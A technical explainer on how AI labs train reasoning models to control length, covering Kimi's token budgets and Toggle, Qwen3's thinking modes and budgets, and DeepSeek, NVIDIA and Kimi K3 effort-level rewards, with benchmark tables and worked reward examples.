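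A budget that depends only on task type is the same for an easy mathematics problem and a very hard one. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a uniform cap on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They trained it with a reward for correctness and cut off long responses, which then counted as wrong.

| Cap in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average tokens, four benchmarks |
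|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9% | 28.9% | 10,177 |
| 8,192 tokens | 81.8% | 24.8% | 2,915 |
| 6,144 tokens | 80.9% | 20.2% | 2,009 |
| 4,096 tokens | 77.7% | 19.2% | 1,646 |

The loosest cap reduced the average length by 71% and accuracy across the four benchmarks by only 1.6 points. The tightest cap lowered the model's AIME score by a third but its MATH-500 score by only about 7%. Before this training, more than 75% of the model's AIME responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500, so the caps affected AIME much more. Moonshot could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by choosing looser budgets for demanding types of task.

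Moonshot says the token budgets significantly improved K2's token efficiency in all domains but gives no figures. K2 scored 49.5% on the 2025 AIME with a limit of 8,192 output tokens. A later reasoning version, K2 Thinking, scored 94.5% and averaged 30,000 tokens per response. The two models were trained differently, so response length cannot account for the whole gap. But a limit of 8,192 tokens would have cut off a typical K2 Thinking response long before it finished.

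### Length-overfitting and Toggle

In February 2026, Moonshot described another drawback of token budgets in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). It reported that models trained under rigid budgets often fail to benefit when they are later allowed more tokens. On complex problems, these models fall back on the truncated reasoning they learned under the budget, even when they have tokens left. Moonshot calls this length-overfitting. A provider that lowers its costs by training under rigid budgets would also lose the option of improving answers with more computation. Moonshot reports the effect as an observation, without measurements.

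Its remedy, called Toggle, switches between two phases of training after every m iterations. In the standard phase, the model can write up to the maximum token limit and earns the ordinary reward for correctness. In the budget phase the reward is

- the ordinary reward, if the response fits the problem's budget or the model's average accuracy on the problem is below a threshold;
- 0 otherwise.

The accuracy threshold is meant to prevent the model from sacrificing quality for efficiency too early. On problems the model usually fails, response length is not limited in either phase.

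Each problem has its own token budget, which is set at the start of training to a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses to that problem. The budget stays fixed after that. Moonshot does not disclose the percentile, the accuracy threshold or the number of iterations in a phase.

Suppose the model's correct responses to a problem at the start of training are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens long, and Moonshot sets the budget at the 50th percentile, which is 5,000 tokens. Later in training, the model writes four new responses to the same problem and gets three right. Its accuracy of 75% is above a threshold of 50%, so the budget applies. K2.5's update, like k1.5's, subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

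| New response | Standard phase: reward | Standard phase: advantage | Budget phase: reward | Budget phase: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens, correct | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4,500 tokens, correct | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 7,000 tokens, correct | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5,500 tokens, wrong | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the budget phase, the update discourages the correct 7,000-token response as strongly as the wrong one. It treats the two responses within the budget the same, though one is 50% longer than the other. If the 7,000-token response had been the only correct one, accuracy would have been 25%, and that response would have kept its full reward in both phases.

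Scoring a long correct answer the same as a wrong one is a severe penalty. *ExpThink* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way learned to write very short answers and lost accuracy. Giving verbose correct answers a reward of 0.3 instead of 0 recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Toggle softens the penalty by exempting problems the model often fails and restoring the full reward in every standard phase.

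The fixed budget also removes the constant pressure to shorten responses that k1.5's comparison creates. Once all the responses to a problem are correct and within the budget, they all earn 1 and the model learns nothing more from them. If Moonshot kept recalculating the budget from recent responses, each round of shortening would lower the limit for the next. However, the formula gives no budget for a problem that the model never solves at the start, because there are no correct responses to measure. Moonshot does not explain what happens if the model later learns to solve it.

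### What Toggle saved

Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking. It shortened output on nearly all benchmarks, by an average of 25% to 30%, with what the company calls a negligible effect on performance. Repeated verification and mechanical calculation became much less common in the chains of thought, which suggests that much of the reduction came from removing unnecessary text.

Toggle's effect also carried over to other subjects. When Moonshot applied it only to mathematics and programming, the model still wrote less on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, with only a marginal loss of accuracy. But both tests consist of self-contained questions, so they do not show whether the effect extends to long agent tasks, where DeepSeek's V3.2 kept checking its work redundantly despite its length penalty.

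The results support Toggle as a way to save tokens, but they do not show that alternating the phases prevents length-overfitting. Testing that would require training one model with Toggle and another with a permanent budget, then comparing how much each improves when given more tokens. Moonshot does not report this comparison. It also does not report a version of K2 Thinking that received the same amount of extra training without Toggle, so the extra training itself may have helped keep accuracy up.

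### K2.5 compared with K2 Thinking

The Kimi Team describes Toggle as part of K2.5's reinforcement learning and says the reward includes a term to control the model's token budget. Their report gives accuracy and average output tokens for K2.5 and K2 Thinking on seven benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the rounded token counts in their report.

| Benchmark | K2 Thinking | K2.5 | Change in tokens |
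|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.5%, 30,000 | 96.1%, 25,000 | −17% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 89.4%, 35,000 | 95.4%, 27,000 | −23% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 89.2%, 32,000 | 91.1%, 24,000 | −25% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 78.6%, 37,000 | 81.8%, 36,000 | −3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.6%, 25,000 | 85.0%, 18,000 | −28% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.5%, 13,000 | 87.6%, 14,000 | +8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 23.9%, 29,000 | 31.5%, 24,000 | −17% |

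K2.5 scored higher than K2 Thinking on all seven tests and used fewer tokens on six. It averaged 24,000 tokens, 16% fewer than K2 Thinking's 28,700. This is well below the 25% to 30% reduction that Moonshot measured when it applied Toggle to K2 Thinking itself. K2.5 used more tokens on GPQA Diamond, though the increase may be very small, since Moonshot rounds to the nearest thousand.

The accuracy threshold, which keeps Toggle from shortening reasoning on problems that the model usually fails, probably does not explain the tiny saving on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Both models did far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, yet K2.5 used 17% fewer tokens there.

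K2.5 and K2 Thinking differ in much more than Toggle. Moonshot started K2.5 from a late checkpoint of the original K2 and trained it on about 15 trillion further tokens of text and images, with more weight on programming. It then fine-tuned the model on responses from several sources, including K2 Thinking, and ran reinforcement learning on images as well as text. The image training alone raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 84.3% to 86.4%, most of the gap between K2 Thinking and K2.5. These changes could also have affected response length. A more capable model may need fewer steps, while training on K2 Thinking's responses may have passed on its longer style of reasoning. The table is therefore evidence that a model can become more accurate and more concise at once, but it does not isolate Toggle's contribution to either change.

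K2.5 still used more tokens than Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek's V3.2. By Moonshot's figures for the same seven benchmarks, Gemini averaged 14,000 tokens and scored higher than K2.5 on six of them, while V3.2 averaged 17,700 and scored lower than K2.5 on all seven. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so small differences in these counts mean little, but K2.5 used about 70% more than Gemini.

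All three of Moonshot's designs apply during training and don't let users control the length of the reasoning. By contrast, Kimi launched K3 in 2026 at maximum effort and promised to add low and high settings later.

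## Thinking modes and thinking budgets in Qwen3

Moonshot shortened its models' reasoning during training, whereas Alibaba's Qwen team let users limit it afterwards. Users of Qwen3, a family of open models released in April 2025, can switch reasoning off for a request or set a thinking budget, the number of tokens after which the software stops the reasoning and has the model answer. The team trained the models to respond to the switch, but not to work within a budget.

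### Four stages of training

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training after pre-training. In the first, Qwen fine-tuned the model on long solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, written by an earlier Qwen reasoning model. It left out any problem that an ordinary model could solve without step-by-step reasoning. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,995 problems whose answers could be checked automatically. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The third stage, Thinking Mode Fusion, added the ability to answer without reasoning, and the fourth applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task.

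Only the two flagship models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through all four stages. The six smaller ones learned from the flagships by distillation, first by imitating their responses in both modes and then by on-policy distillation. Qwen says this took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage training.

### Thinking Mode Fusion

After the second stage, the model reasoned before every answer. To add a mode without reasoning, Qwen fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. To make the examples with reasoning, Qwen had the stage-two model solve the stage-one problems again and kept a selection of its responses, so that the new training would not damage what the model could already do. The examples without reasoning covered programming, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other tasks.

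Both kinds of example contain the user's message, followed by a block for the reasoning and then the answer. The block holds a chain of thought if the message contains the flag /think and is empty if it contains /no_think. Qwen left /think out of some of the reasoning examples, which made reasoning the default. It also inserted flags at random into longer conversations and had each response follow the most recent flag.

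Developers can turn off thinking more reliably with the empty block than with the flag. Their software can write the block at the start of the response, and the model then continues directly with the answer. Raschka calls the flag a soft switch and the block a hard one. On Qwen's own test of flag-following, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.7 after the third training stage. It scored 98.9 after the fourth stage, which rewarded it for obeying the flags.

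How much a user loses by switching reasoning off depends on the task. The table gives the largest model's scores in *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

| Benchmark | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| MATH-500 | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 95.6 | 96.1 |

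### Stopping the reasoning at a budget

To enforce the thinking budget, the software counts reasoning tokens as the model generates them and stops generation when they reach the user's limit. It adds a fixed sentence to the unfinished reasoning, which mentions the user's limited time and continues "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". It then closes the reasoning block, and the model writes an answer based on the reasoning so far. The prompt does not include the limit, so the model cannot take it into account before the cutoff.

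Qwen states that the ability to answer after reasoning is cut short was "not explicitly trained" and emerged from Thinking Mode Fusion. A model that has learned to answer after full reasoning and after none could plausibly also answer after partial reasoning. However, Qwen does not report how the stage-two model handled the same interruption, so it is unclear whether fusion was necessary. NVIDIA, by contrast, trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on truncated reasoning.

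Users can set the thinking budget when they run the model. It was not part of the training reward, so it is not an efficiency objective. If the user sets no budget, the length of the model's reasoning is unaffected.

### Whether another stage rewarded brevity

As Qwen describes them, none of the four stages favoured shorter reasoning for the same result. In the first stage, Qwen removed solutions with substantial repetition, which would have cut some padding, but it mentions no length filter. It also mentions no length penalty in the second stage, though it does not give the full reward formula.

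The fourth stage rewarded the model for following instructions about length, which teaches it to match a requested length rather than to be brief. Qwen tracked this with creative-writing tasks scored by how far the text was from the requested length, so a story lost points for being too short as well as too long. The same stage used a reward model trained on human preferences, which carries the usual risk of an unintended length bias.

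Thinking mode fusion comes closest to an efficiency objective, since it taught the model to skip reasoning on request. But the examples without reasoning did not train it to reason more briefly when reasoning was on. Qwen said the purpose was to let developers control reasoning and avoid the cost and complexity of running two separate models.

### Accuracy at different budgets

The Qwen team plotted its largest model's accuracy against the thinking budget on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. It reported that accuracy improved smoothly as the budget grew, and expected further gains beyond 32,000 tokens. Other researchers later measured the effect in smaller models, though they did not all stop the model in the same way.

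The crudest method is to limit the total output and grade the result. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) used this method on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length.

| Output limit in tokens | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 7.7% | 62.4% |
| 1,024 | 79.2% | 76.3% |
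| 2,048 | 90.4% | 77.6% |
| 4,096 | 91.5% | 77.6% |

With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-32B scored far below a model that it beat by 14 points at 4,096 tokens. Even at the highest limit, 15% of its responses were unfinished. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compares finished and unfinished responses on the same problems for a model in thinking mode with a limit of 512 tokens. The model was right 99.0% of the time when it finished by itself and 31.8% of the time when the limit cut it off. Some of that gap arises because easier problems need less reasoning.

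Qwen's method avoids part of this loss by reserving tokens for the answer. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared a plain limit of 512 tokens for Qwen3-14B with a setup that stopped the reasoning at 512 tokens and then allowed 1,500 more for the answer. Across three tests, the share of responses that ran into the limit was 53 to 97 percentage points lower with the second setup, and the share from which the grading software could extract an answer was 53 to 78 points higher. The second setup allowed almost four times as many tokens in total, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the forced stop.

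Forcing an answer does not make up for the reasoning that was cut off, though. When *Settle* (2026) made Qwen3-4B answer at several token limits, the model scored 95.2% at 16,000 tokens, 87.7% at 4,096 and 80.8% at 2,560. At 16,000 tokens, forcing answers added only 1.3 points, because the model nearly always finished on its own.

A very small reasoning budget can even be worse than no reasoning. In *S1Arena-MM*, a benchmark of quick decisions about images, video and sound, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning at limits from 128 to 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 128 tokens, Google's DiffusionGemma scored more than 13 points lower than with no reasoning. Stopping early may leave the model with an idea it would have rejected if it had kept reasoning.

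### Being cut off and planning for a limit

A token limit that the model can take into account differs from one that interrupts it. Suppose the model has a limit of 150 tokens and is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both.

A model without information about the limit might begin with small cases. The numbers 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12 qualify, so there are six in every block of 15, and six fifteenths of 1,000 is 400. The model then writes that 1,000 is not a multiple of 15 and starts to check the leftover numbers. The software stops it there and inserts the fixed sentence, and the model answers 400 instead of the correct 401.

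A model that plans for 150 tokens would choose a method short enough to fit. It would count 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both, then calculate 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401. It would skip the small cases and the checking, and finish in fewer than 150 tokens.

Interrupting the first model a little later would have done no harm if it had already reached 401 and was checking it again. Such harmless interruptions may be common, since *Settle* found that models working on MATH-500 often settled on the correct answer well before they stopped reasoning.

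Stating the limit in the prompt does not make Qwen3 plan in this way. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted two of the smaller models to reason within a given number of tokens and measured their output.

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 tokens, 92.0% correct | 397 tokens, 97.3% correct |
| 512 | 667 tokens, 90.0% correct | 479 tokens, 94.0% correct |
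| 1,024 | 735 tokens, 89.3% correct | 565 tokens, 96.7% correct |

Both models exceeded the smallest budget and fell short of the largest. Quadrupling the requested length made the reasoning about 70% longer in one model and 40% longer in the other, so *Inference for Reasoning Models* is slightly too strong when it concludes that the problem determines the length and the request does not. Still, a user who needs to stay under 256 tokens could not rely on either model. The problems were easy enough for the models that accuracy hardly varied, so the test provides little evidence about harder ones.

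Training a model to use fewer tokens preserves accuracy much better than lowering its token limit. In *Settle*, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to stop by itself used 40% fewer tokens than the original at the 16,000-token limit and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. Lowering the original model's limit to 4,096 saved 35% of tokens but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a wider gap when the model was not forced to answer at the limit. Qwen3-4B averaged 62.4% across several benchmarks with about 8,000 tokens available, but 31.9% with 2,048, because 93% of its attempts hit the lower limit. Two versions trained to be concise scored 61.0% and 62.3% while using about 2,000 tokens on average.

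The comparison slightly favors training because it matches average lengths, not maximum ones. A concise model can average 2,000 tokens by writing 500 on an easy problem and 6,000 on a hard one. A limit of 2,048 would save no tokens on the easy problem and would cut off the hard one before the model finished. Uniform caps in training similarly do the most harm on the AIME. The trained models generally stop earlier, but they still do not plan their reasoning to fit a token budget that the user chooses.

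### Separate models, and then effort levels

In July 2025 Qwen went back to separate open models, some that always reason and others that never do. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal of the April design. In its documentation, Qwen attributes the change to community input and "insights from further research", without naming the research. Fla, in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 debuts with improved training and abilities*, reported that Qwen trained the two kinds separately to improve quality.

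Qwen's earlier results are consistent with that reason. With reasoning on, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 83.8% after the second stage to 81.9% after the third, which combined the two modes, and 81.4% after the fourth. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 68.4% to 67.2% and then 65.7%. Qwen suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model on hard problems, and accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. The losses are small, however, and combining the modes may not have caused them.

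Alibaba kept the combined design in its paid service. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* guide, updated in December 2025, lists the hosted Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Flash as models that let users turn thinking on or off. One listed version of Flash is dated 28 July 2025, the same month as the split. The switch returned to the open models with Qwen3.5, released in 2026, which reasons by default but can also answer without reasoning, according to Qwen's *Thinking* guide. Developers can still set a thinking budget, but the /think and /no_think flags work only on older models.

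Qwen3.8, from August 2026, added effort levels. Qwen's model card for the 27-billion-parameter version lists low, medium and xhigh, with xhigh as the default, and developers can also turn reasoning off. For the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the same three levels and "none". In the card for the open version of that model, as Interfaze reproduces it, Qwen advises developers not to turn reasoning off.

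Qwen3.8's effort levels work through the prompt, as such settings usually do. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, edwardyoon79 pointed out in *Update chat_template.jinja* that the software inserts a sentence naming the level into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. A user of the related Qwen3.8-Flash-Next complained in *Changing reasoning effort requires rebuilding whole kv cache* that changing the level alters a line near the start, so the software has to reprocess a 100,000-token conversation. Unlike the thinking budget, an effort level gives the model a chance to adjust from its first token. The model card does not explain how Qwen trained the model to do so.

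The older thinking-budget control may not work on Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model. APIYI, a company that resells access to the model, tested the budget and found that it had no effect. When APIYI limited the output to a single token, it still paid for 1,045 reasoning tokens.

Qwen warns that low effort does not always save time or tokens in agent tasks, because a model that analyses too little may fail and have to try again. Lin and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on and off, but did not test the effort levels. On single decisions about images, reasoning raised accuracy from 64.8% to about 70% and used about 400 tokens per decision. In BALROG, a set of games in which every move affects the next, reasoning raised average progress from 8.1% to 28.0% and used an average of 1,636 tokens per decision.

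## How open-weight developers train selectable effort levels

Qwen has not explained how it trained Qwen3.8 to respond to effort levels, but four other developers of open-weight models have described at least part of their methods. DeepSeek, Moonshot, NVIDIA and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab all made the training reward depend on the effort requested. The reward penalizes long responses more at low effort than at high effort, so the model learns to match its response length to the setting. A single penalty for all requests could only change the model's response length in general.

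### The price of a token

The simplest version of the idea charges a price for each token and lets the effort level set the price:

reward = correctness − price × number of tokens

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem with 1,000 tokens, 80% with 4,000 and 90% with 16,000. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1, the expected reward is the chance of success minus the penalty for the tokens used.

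| Price per 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (low effort) | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.70 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 (medium effort) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4,000 |
| 0.005 (high effort) | 0.595 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 16,000 |

Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which increases the expected reward if the length penalty is below about 0.067 per thousand tokens. The next 12,000 tokens add only 10 points, so they increase the expected reward only if the penalty is below about 0.008. The model learns how long to reason without calculating these thresholds. It generates rollouts of various lengths at each effort level, and the updates reinforce the lengths that scored best at that level.

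A single length penalty can produce different lengths for different problems, which a uniform token limit cannot do. If 1,000 tokens already solve an easy problem 99% of the time, 1,000 is the best length at all three penalties. The method can fail on hard problems. If the chances of success at the three lengths are 5%, 10% and 60%, the expected rewards at the medium penalty are 0, −0.1 and −0.2, so 1,000 tokens is again best. The model would then use fewer tokens on the hard problem than on the moderate one, because a short attempt that will probably fail has a higher expected reward than a long one. The long attempt is worthwhile only at the lowest penalty.

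### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a single length penalty, and the experimental Speciale with a lighter one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, each with three modes. Non-think answers without reasoning, High reasons first, and Max reasons for longer. DeepSeek trained specialist models with reinforcement learning, using a different length penalty and context window for each mode. Max had the lighter penalty and the longer window. The report gives no formula for the penalties, so it is unclear whether they were applied per token, above a threshold or in some other way.

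DeepSeek then merged the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, using more than ten teachers covering various subjects. At each token of the student's response, DeepSeek compared the student's probabilities with a teacher's over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because using only the token the student wrote gave noisier updates and often made training unstable.

The student can learn a teacher's typical reasoning length because the comparison includes the marker that ends the reasoning. Where the High teacher would probably stop and the Max teacher would probably start another check, the student learns to follow the teacher that matches the mode in the prompt.

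For Max, the software also places an instruction at the start of the system prompt. It requires "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and that the model write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. According to Raschka, the instruction selects behaviour that DeepSeek created in training. The wording may also lengthen the reasoning somewhat, and DeepSeek does not separate the two effects.

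### V4.1-Flash's effort scale

The most complete disclosure of a token price comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model that DeepSeek began serving with selectable effort in September. The system prompt states the effort as a number from 1 to 100 and explains that higher values request more thorough reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model answered each problem several times at each of a limited number of effort levels. The software deducted from the reward of every response

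deduction = the smaller of C and k(b) × (reasoning tokens ÷ reference length)

where b is the effort level, C is the largest deduction allowed and k(b) sets the price of a token. The price falls exponentially as effort rises:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − lowest level) ÷ τ)

Here k₀ is the penalty at the lowest effort level, and raising effort by τ reduces the penalty to about 37% of its previous value. DeepSeek does not publish the constants or the effort levels it used in training. The table illustrates the formula with assumed levels of 25, 50, 75 and 100, a τ of 25 and a k₀ of 0.1 per thousand tokens. It applies the resulting penalties to the problem with success rates of 60%, 80% and 90%.

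| Effort | Price per 1,000 tokens | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.037 | 4,000 |
| 75 | 0.014 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 16,000 |

DeepSeek chose an exponential schedule because it expected each extra token to help less than the one before. If the benefit of further reasoning also shrinks exponentially, equal steps in effort should add equal numbers of tokens to the best length. DeepSeek presents this as a rough motivation that applies only below the maximum deduction, and does not claim that measured lengths must follow it.

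The maximum deduction, C, must be neither too large nor too small. If a right answer earns 1 and C is below 1, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one at the same effort. But once a response reaches the maximum deduction, further tokens don't lower its reward. With C at 0.3 and a deduction of 0.1 per thousand tokens, that happens at 3,000 tokens. The 16,000-token attempt then has an expected reward of 0.6, against 0.5 for the 1,000-token one, so the longest attempt becomes the best one at the lowest effort. In this example, C must exceed 0.4 to prevent that.

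The training software compares each response only with others to the same problem at the same effort. Otherwise a short, wrong low-effort response would count against low effort, because the high-effort responses in its group would be correct more often. DeepSeek's method section describes subtracting the group's mean reward but not dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing can cancel the weight of a length penalty, so training would favor short answers equally strongly at low and high effort on any problem the model always solves. An appendix mentions reward normalization, so the exact calculation is uncertain.

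Unlike the V3.2 report, this one makes clear that the length penalty also applies to wrong answers. If all the responses in a group are wrong, the update favours the shortest, which creates some risk of the collapse that Lee and colleagues observed.

DeepSeek also had to remove unintended pressures on length. In V4.1-Flash's training, generation and updating overlap, so short rollouts finish first and fill most of the early batches. DeepSeek discards some of these early rollouts and limits how many from each dataset run at once. When other jobs interrupted V4's training, restarting unfinished rollouts from the beginning would have favoured short ones, which are more likely to finish between interruptions. The software therefore saves every token and resumes where it stopped. Without these corrections, the models could have become briefer at every effort level, regardless of the length penalty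 DeepSeek had set.

In another part of V4.1-Flash's training, DeepSeek penalized time instead of tokens. It trained the model to lead a team of agents, giving it a reward for completing the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for latency. The software estimates latency from the token counts and tool running times along the longest chain of steps that had to wait for one another. Two teammates that each write 10,000 tokens at the same time therefore receive about half the penalty of one agent that writes 20,000. This design makes answers arrive sooner but does not necessarily reduce the total number of tokens, and could even increase it.

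### Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, released in July 2026, uses a similar scale from 0 to 1. According to Raschka's account of its technical report, most of Inkling's training after pre-training was reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million rollouts. For each rollout, the company stated the desired effort in the system message and adjusted the per-token penalty to match. Users can then request a specific effort, such as 0.8. The company doesn't disclose the reward formula or the penalty values, or say whether the earlier fine-tuning examples also carried effort values. Raschka reconstructs the reward as a correctness reward minus a per-token penalty that depends on effort, the same form as the illustrative reward above.

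A numerical scale lets users choose settings between the trained ones. DeepSeek found that V4.1-Flash produces outputs of intermediate length at effort values the model was not trained on. DeepSeek's public service offers only three presets: low (50), high (75) and max (100). "Low" is therefore the middle of the scale, and customers cannot choose the lowest settings that DeepSeek tested.

NVIDIA relied more on examples. Nemotron 3 Ultra has a regular reasoning mode, a medium-effort mode and a mode without reasoning. According to Raschka, NVIDIA introduced the medium-effort mode by fine-tuning the model on responses that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b generated at its own medium setting. NVIDIA then trained the mode further through reinforcement learning with length-based reward adjustments, but only about 2.5% of the reinforcement learning prompts used the mode, covering mathematics, science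 and programming. The small share suggests that NVIDIA was mainly refining behavior the model had already learned from the examples.

NVIDIA also prepared the model for users who set a hard limit on reasoning. It cut complete chains of thought off at random points and kept the original final answers. The training did not reinforce the marker that closes the reasoning at the cut, presumably because the model would otherwise learn to stop at random places. In the earlier counting problem, where a cutoff left the model with 400 instead of 401, such an example would pair the unfinished reasoning with the answer 401. This teaches the model to go beyond what it has written so far, which may help when the remaining step is small but trains it to guess when most of the solution is missing.

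Users can combine the two controls, for instance by setting a 4,000-token limit on a medium-effort request to stop unusually long responses. The software adds the medium-effort instruction to the user's latest message, so changing that instruction should not force the model to reprocess a long conversation, a problem that a Qwen3.8-Flash-Next user complained about.

### Kimi K3's falling budget

Moonshot used token budgets to train Kimi K3's effort levels. The abstract of the Kimi K3 technical report, published in July 2026, mentions reinforcement learning at several effort levels on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to Raschka, Moonshot first estimated a token budget for each problem. It trained a max-effort model with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to produce high-effort and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents,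 producing nine specialist models.

The engineering newsletter codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that Moonshot used on-policy distillation to combine nine specialist models into one, and that the teacher for each rollout was the specialist for its domain and effort level. A coding request at low effort therefore has a different teacher from the same request at max effort.

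This order of training plausibly helps because the low-effort specialists start from a model that has already learned to solve the problems at length, which gives them more correct solutions to shorten. Separate specialists may also reduce length-overfitting, the problem that Toggle addressed in K2.5. A tight budget for low effort need not damage the max-effort model, though the final model still has to learn from both.

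Raschka reports that on simple tasks with verifiable answers, a correct response within the budget earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and any response over the budget earns −1. A wrong answer within the budget therefore scores higher than a right answer over it. The table shows an example in which the budget is 5,000 tokens and only the longest of four responses is correct. It assumes that K3's update subtracts the mean reward, as K2.5's did.

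| Response | Reward for correctness alone | Advantage | Reward under K3's rule | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 4,000 tokens, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 4,500 tokens, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 9,000 tokens, correct | 1 | +0.75 | −1 | −0.75 |

K3's rule exactly reverses the update, making the three wrong responses more likely and the only correct one less likely. Neither Raschka nor codepointer mentions an exemption like Toggle's for problems the model usually fails.

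The negative reward also makes it risky to try a method of uncertain length. Suppose a careful method exceeds the budget half the time and is right in 90% of the attempts that fit. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.05. A quick guess with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.1, so the rule favours guessing. If overlong responses earned 0 instead, the careful method's expected reward would be 0.45, well above the guess's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with a rule closer to this second one. The effort setting determines Beam's budget, and the software stops a rollout that exhausts it and gives no reward for correctness. Beam's training also applies a linear length penalty, so longer responses earn less even within the budget.

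K3's rule is more likely to penalize useful reasoning when budgets are tight, so the risk is greatest for the low-effort specialists, which have the tightest budgets. If budgets are generous enough for nearly every correct solution to fit, the rule mostly removes runaway responses. It puts no pressure on length within the budget. When every response in a group is wrong but within budget, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. V4.1-Flash's formula, by contrast, can push the model towards ever shorter wrong answers. Moonshot uses other reward designs for agent tasks and for answers that a program cannot check, so the example does not describe all of K3's training.

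### What higher effort buys

Most of V4-Pro's accuracy gain on reasoning tasks came from going from no reasoning to High. Going from High to Max helped much less on most tests, with some large exceptions, as these scores from *DeepSeek-V4* show.

| Benchmark | Non-think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
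| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual questions) | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| SWE Verified (programming) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| MCPAtlas (use of tools) | 69.4% | 74.2% | 73.6% |

Surprisingly, High barely improved on Non-think on factual questions, while Max added almost 12 points. Some of these differences come from the test setup rather than the trained effort level. On knowledge and reasoning tests, DeepSeek gave Non-think, High and Max context windows of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens, respectively. For mathematics, it also gave V4-Pro at Max a different prompt, which asked for a rigorous proof as well as an answer.

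*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that raising a single model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. More than half of that gain came from MathArena Apex, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. Accuracy rose only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.6 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, although responses at least doubled in length on every benchmark.

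At low effort, the model still worked longer on harder problems. At effort 25, it averaged 4,600 tokens on the 2026 AIME and more than six times as many on MathArena Apex. A large penalty per token could have taught it to give up early on hard problems, but evidently DeepSeek's penalty at that level was small enough, or the model's habit of working longer on hard problems strong enough, to prevent this.

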